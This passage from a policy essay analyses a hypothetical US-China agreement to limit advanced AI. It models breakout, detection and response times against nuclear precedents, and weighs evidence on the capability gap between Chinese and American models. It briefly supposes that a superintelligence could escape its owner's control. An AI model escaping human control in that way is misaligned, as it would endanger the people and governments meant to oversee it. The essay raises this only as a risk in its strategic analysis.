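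The obvious remedy, a stricter limit, would help the slower party stop a violation but put it further behind if it had to match one. If both parties gave up half their chips, and breakout time depended only on chips, F would rise to 12 months and S to 36. The slower party could then stop a violation with four months to spare. If it had to match the violation instead, it would be 26 months behind, because doubling both breakout times also doubles the difference between them.

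| Change to the agreement | F | S | Time to spare for stopping the faster party | Faster party's lead if the other matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | None (2 months late) | 14 months |
| Both halve their chips | 12 | 36 | 4 months | 26 months |
| Both double their chips | 3 | 9 | None (5 months late) | 8 months |
| Faster party cuts to the slower party's level | 18 | 18 | 10 months | 2 months |
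| Slower party builds up to the faster party's level | 6 | 6 | None (2 months late) | 2 months |

If a decisive lead were 12 months, the original agreement would be unsafe both for a party that could stop violations and for one that could only match them. Halving everyone's chips would make it safe for the first, and doubling them would make it safe for the second. A government's view of how strict the limits should be may therefore depend on which response it trusts. Of the changes in the table, only a cut by the faster party alone helps in both cases.

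Quicker detection also helps with both, but not enough in this example. Even if the slower party noticed the violation at once, its six-month response would finish only as the six-month breakout ended, so it would have to respond faster too. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it, such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. That could save some of the months that officials would otherwise spend persuading each other.

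The faster party has much less to fear. If the slower one cheated in the original example, the faster one could stop it with ten months to spare. It could also start matching in month 2 and finish in month 8, ten months ahead of the violator. Even if it missed the violation for almost a year, it could still finish first.

This makes the negotiation awkward, because the party that needs the agreement least for its own security would have to give up the most. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft. A leading country might accept that loss if it expected to lose its lead anyway, or if it feared the technology more than it feared its rival.

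But matching does not help a government that fears the technology itself. If a superintelligence could escape its owner's control, a second one built in a hurry would only add to the danger. Scher and colleagues hold roughly this view, so they have to rely on stopping a breakout. Matching is a tolerable fallback only for people who mainly worry about what a rival would do with a system it controlled.

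### How far apart the United States and China are

In the formula, the lead equals the detection time plus S − F, the difference between the two breakout times. Inspectors can shorten the detection time, but they can do little to change the gap between breakout times. Nobody has measured that gap for the United States and China. The nearest evidence is how far Chinese models trail American ones.

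Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

By some measures the gap has narrowed since. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), compared the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models, which the public cannot download. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, the Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had found open models six to ten months behind closed ones.

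Epoch AI finds that, on its broader index of capabilities, the best open models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. It also estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four. Companies release models in jumps, which probably explains much of the discrepancy.

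News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to use. In April Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a record low of 6 percent for June, from Bloomberg Intelligence. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record. Six percent can hardly be a record low a few months after 2.7, so the figures must come from different scales, and none of them is a length of time.

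How far a Chinese model appears to trail the US frontier can depend heavily on the choice of test. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates that the model was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the score, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's index uses item response theory, like the ν-CLEAR scores for nuclear proficiency, so hard and revealing tests count for more.

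The gap looked wider in offensive cybersecurity. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, with 41 flaws in browser software, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

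These estimates measure how long ago American companies had a model as good as China's best. A country trying to match a violator would care more about how long it would take to reach the current frontier. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That is a gap of 11 months, with a 90 percent range of about nine to 14. It is longer than the gap measured by looking back partly because Chinese scores on the index are rising more slowly.

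Even the forward gap may understate S − F. Chinese companies have caught up partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A government that broke out in secret would be unlikely to let its rival query the new model for distillation. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says that better American safeguards against distillation have already helped delay GLM-5.5, the Chinese company Z.AI's next flagship model. Nobody knows how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models overall.

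A long pause could instead shrink S − F. If the agreement froze the best permitted models, China could catch up with them, and the remaining difference would depend mostly on chips, researchers and unpublished methods.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). It is narrow compared with the years that separated most threshold states from the nuclear powers. But if S − F were four to 14 months and detection took two months, the violator's lead would still be six to 16 months.

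### Whether a lead of months would be decisive

The argument that a short lead could be decisive rests on AI automating AI research. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for this automation range from 2028 to 2033. After that, they expect a feedback loop that might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. A rival that crossed the threshold ten months late would then face a much stronger system than the one it had just matched.

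In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very large AI lead would not let one nuclear power safely conquer another. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To escape retaliation, the leader in AI would have to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once or build an almost perfect defence.

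Destroying an arsenal takes thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the attack. If it took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working (invented figures), the chance that all of them worked would be 37 percent. Planners could tolerate some failures, but not missing a submarine.

Two American specialists, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, explain in an interview with 80,000 Hours why nuclear submarines are hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. The defender could also jam sensors and play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false targets. One submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

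Fearon points out that even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear bombs delivered by other means. A country that feared a new missile shield could try to smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance. He also expects organisations to slow the adoption of new weapons. An AI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, settle arguments and train an army to use it.

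The disagreement is largely about speed. Defensive measures take time, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities could change the conclusion. Temporary advantages have occurred before. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, though it was never confident it could destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, but a lead could be decisive in other ways. Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than they protect its companies or computer networks, and no leader could credibly threaten nuclear war over a lost export market. They also offer no protection against an AI that its own developers can't control. If the United States or China led by a few months, the other would probably keep its independence, but the lead might still bring large and lasting economic gains.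 The worst case depends on a takeoff that nobody can rule out.

An agreement also has to allow for what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that the fear of a disarming attack could provoke preventive action even if such an attack were technically impossible. As Lalwani suggests, a president might doubt that an AI had really located every Chinese missile. Those doubts would restrain the United States, but China's leaders couldn't count on them.

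The volume also contains an argument against holding both countries just below the threshold for years. Sarah Kreps thinks that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very advanced AI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, and that a pause would prolong it. Miles Brundage replies in effect that racing is worse, because competition makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's point is a serious objection to a pause without inspections, but it has less force if inspectors can show each side what the other is doing.

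### Where the nuclear precedent fits badly

Most threshold states were much weaker than the countries policing them. The United States could threaten to end its alliance with South Korea, and it could bomb Iran. But the United States may well be the country closest to a forbidden AI system, and no other country could easily stop it. R might then be longer than any realistic F, so China would have to fall back on matching, the response that unequal breakout times make weakest.

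The United States and China also differ from Japan in having their own nuclear weapons and no protector. If Fearon is right, these weapons partly substitute for a protector, because they reassure the slower party that losing the AI race would not mean invasion. But they don't give either country a way to hold the other to its promise.

Other differences lie in the technology.

| | Nuclear capacity | AI capacity | Effect in the two-party model |
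|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Few civil uses for uranium near weapons grade | Chips do civil and military work all day | D is longer |
| Methods | A bomb's worth of enrichment takes the same work every year | Training a given system takes fewer operations every year | F and S shrink |
| Feedback | Enriched uranium does not improve centrifuges | AI helps to develop better AI | F and S shrink, and each month of lead is worth more |
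| Forbidden item | An agreed quantity of material | No agreed test | Nobody knows F or S precisely |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | A finished model can be copied in full | Stopping after completion may be useless |

Better methods would quickly undo strict limits. Under the stricter agreement in the invented example, the breakout times are 12 months for F and 36 for S. If the operations needed fell by a factor of three each year and both parties had the new methods, those times would drop to 4 and 12 months within a year. The four-month margin for stopping a violation would disappear in less than five months. F's lead would shrink from 26 months to 10, which would make matching easier. But if only F had the new methods, its lead would grow to 34 months.

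Training operations are also a poor measure of the capabilities an agreement would need to limit. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and it scores 126 on the index. By the same estimates, a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 took less than a quarter as many and scores 145. Grok 3, from the American company xAI, took more than 70 times as many operations as that Qwen3 model but scores lower, at 139. Governments could base the limit on test scores instead, but they would then have to agree on the tests, and the estimates for Kimi K3 suggest that would be hard.

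Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by doing more computation while they answer, without a new training run. Counting training operations would miss these gains.

Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman are pessimistic about conventional treaties for these reasons. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, they place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading governments and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This might reduce the risk of military surprises, but it would do little about a forbidden general-purpose system, which a company could train in an ordinary commercial data centre.

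### Reasons to think AI is easier

AI is much easier to control than uranium in one respect. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. The special steel and carbon fibre for centrifuges, by contrast, have Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers.

Control over new chips matters more for a pause lasting years than for a six-month breakout, though. It is also lopsided, because the most important companies are in the United States and countries friendly to it. They could lengthen China's breakout time by refusing to sell to it, but they would be far less willing to do the same to the United States. Cutting off only China would widen S − F and leave China even further behind if it had to match.

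Training is also easier to notice than work on a warhead. Daley points out that a large run can leave evidence before the model is finished, so inspectors could raise the alarm partway through F.

The lack of a precise definition is a smaller problem than it seems. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never defined "manufacture", and 8 kg of plutonium is only a proxy for a bomb. An AI agreement could also use a crude limit, as long as it was cautious and the parties could tighten it. Daley accepts training computation as a reasonable measure for the near term and expects it to need replacing. But the parties would have to renegotiate every year or two, and each revision would affect them unequally.

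The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their arsenals without a stronger state to protect them, so powerful rivals can make such agreements. Those agreements rested partly on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. The United States and China can also destroy each other, although China has fewer weapons. Whether that would be enough to support an AI agreement again depends on whether a lead in AI could let one side take that ability away from the other.

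### Which conditions two AI powers could reproduce

Many of the technical conditions under which other countries tolerate Japan's plutonium have workable AI equivalents. Both countries could declare their large data centres, admit inspectors and publish their computing capacity every year. They could also place some chips abroad, as Japan left plutonium in Europe, as long as the host was not a close ally of either party.

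Japan's practice of keeping plutonium mixed with uranium suggests a further measure. An agreement could require owners to keep permitted chips in small groups, without the fast connections that large training runs need. Someone who wanted to break out would first have to rewire the data centre, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing.

Such a delay has an advantage over cutting chips because, if it is the same for both parties, it makes a violation easier to stop without making it harder to match. If rewiring took each party three months, the breakout times in the original example would rise from 6 and 18 months to 9 and 21. The slower party could then stop a violation with a month to spare, and if it had to match instead, the violator's lead would still be 14 months. In practice the party with more chips would have more rewiring to do, but probably also more engineers to do it.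 The rule would slow some permitted work, and developers might learn to train well over slower connections.

The political conditions of the Japanese case are much harder to copy. The United States and China trust each other less than Washington trusted Japan, so each would need longer warning than Washington had in that case. The one-year breakout standard applied to Iran is therefore a better comparison, although no coalition could force the United States or China to comply.

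An American government would therefore have to choose to lengthen its own breakout time. In the original example, the faster party would have to give up two-thirds of its chips to reach equality. China would have to accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy a rival that already restricts China's chip supply. American leaders would presumably want a lot in return for a longer breakout time, and verifying China's compliance may not be enough, because the faster party gains least from inspections.

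Daley describes a more modest bargain, in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not cap what they build. They would not have to make cuts or agree on a definition of a forbidden system. This would shorten D but leave F and S unchanged. In the original example, cutting detection from two months to almost nothing would reduce the lead from 14 months to about 12, so the slower party would still be far behind.
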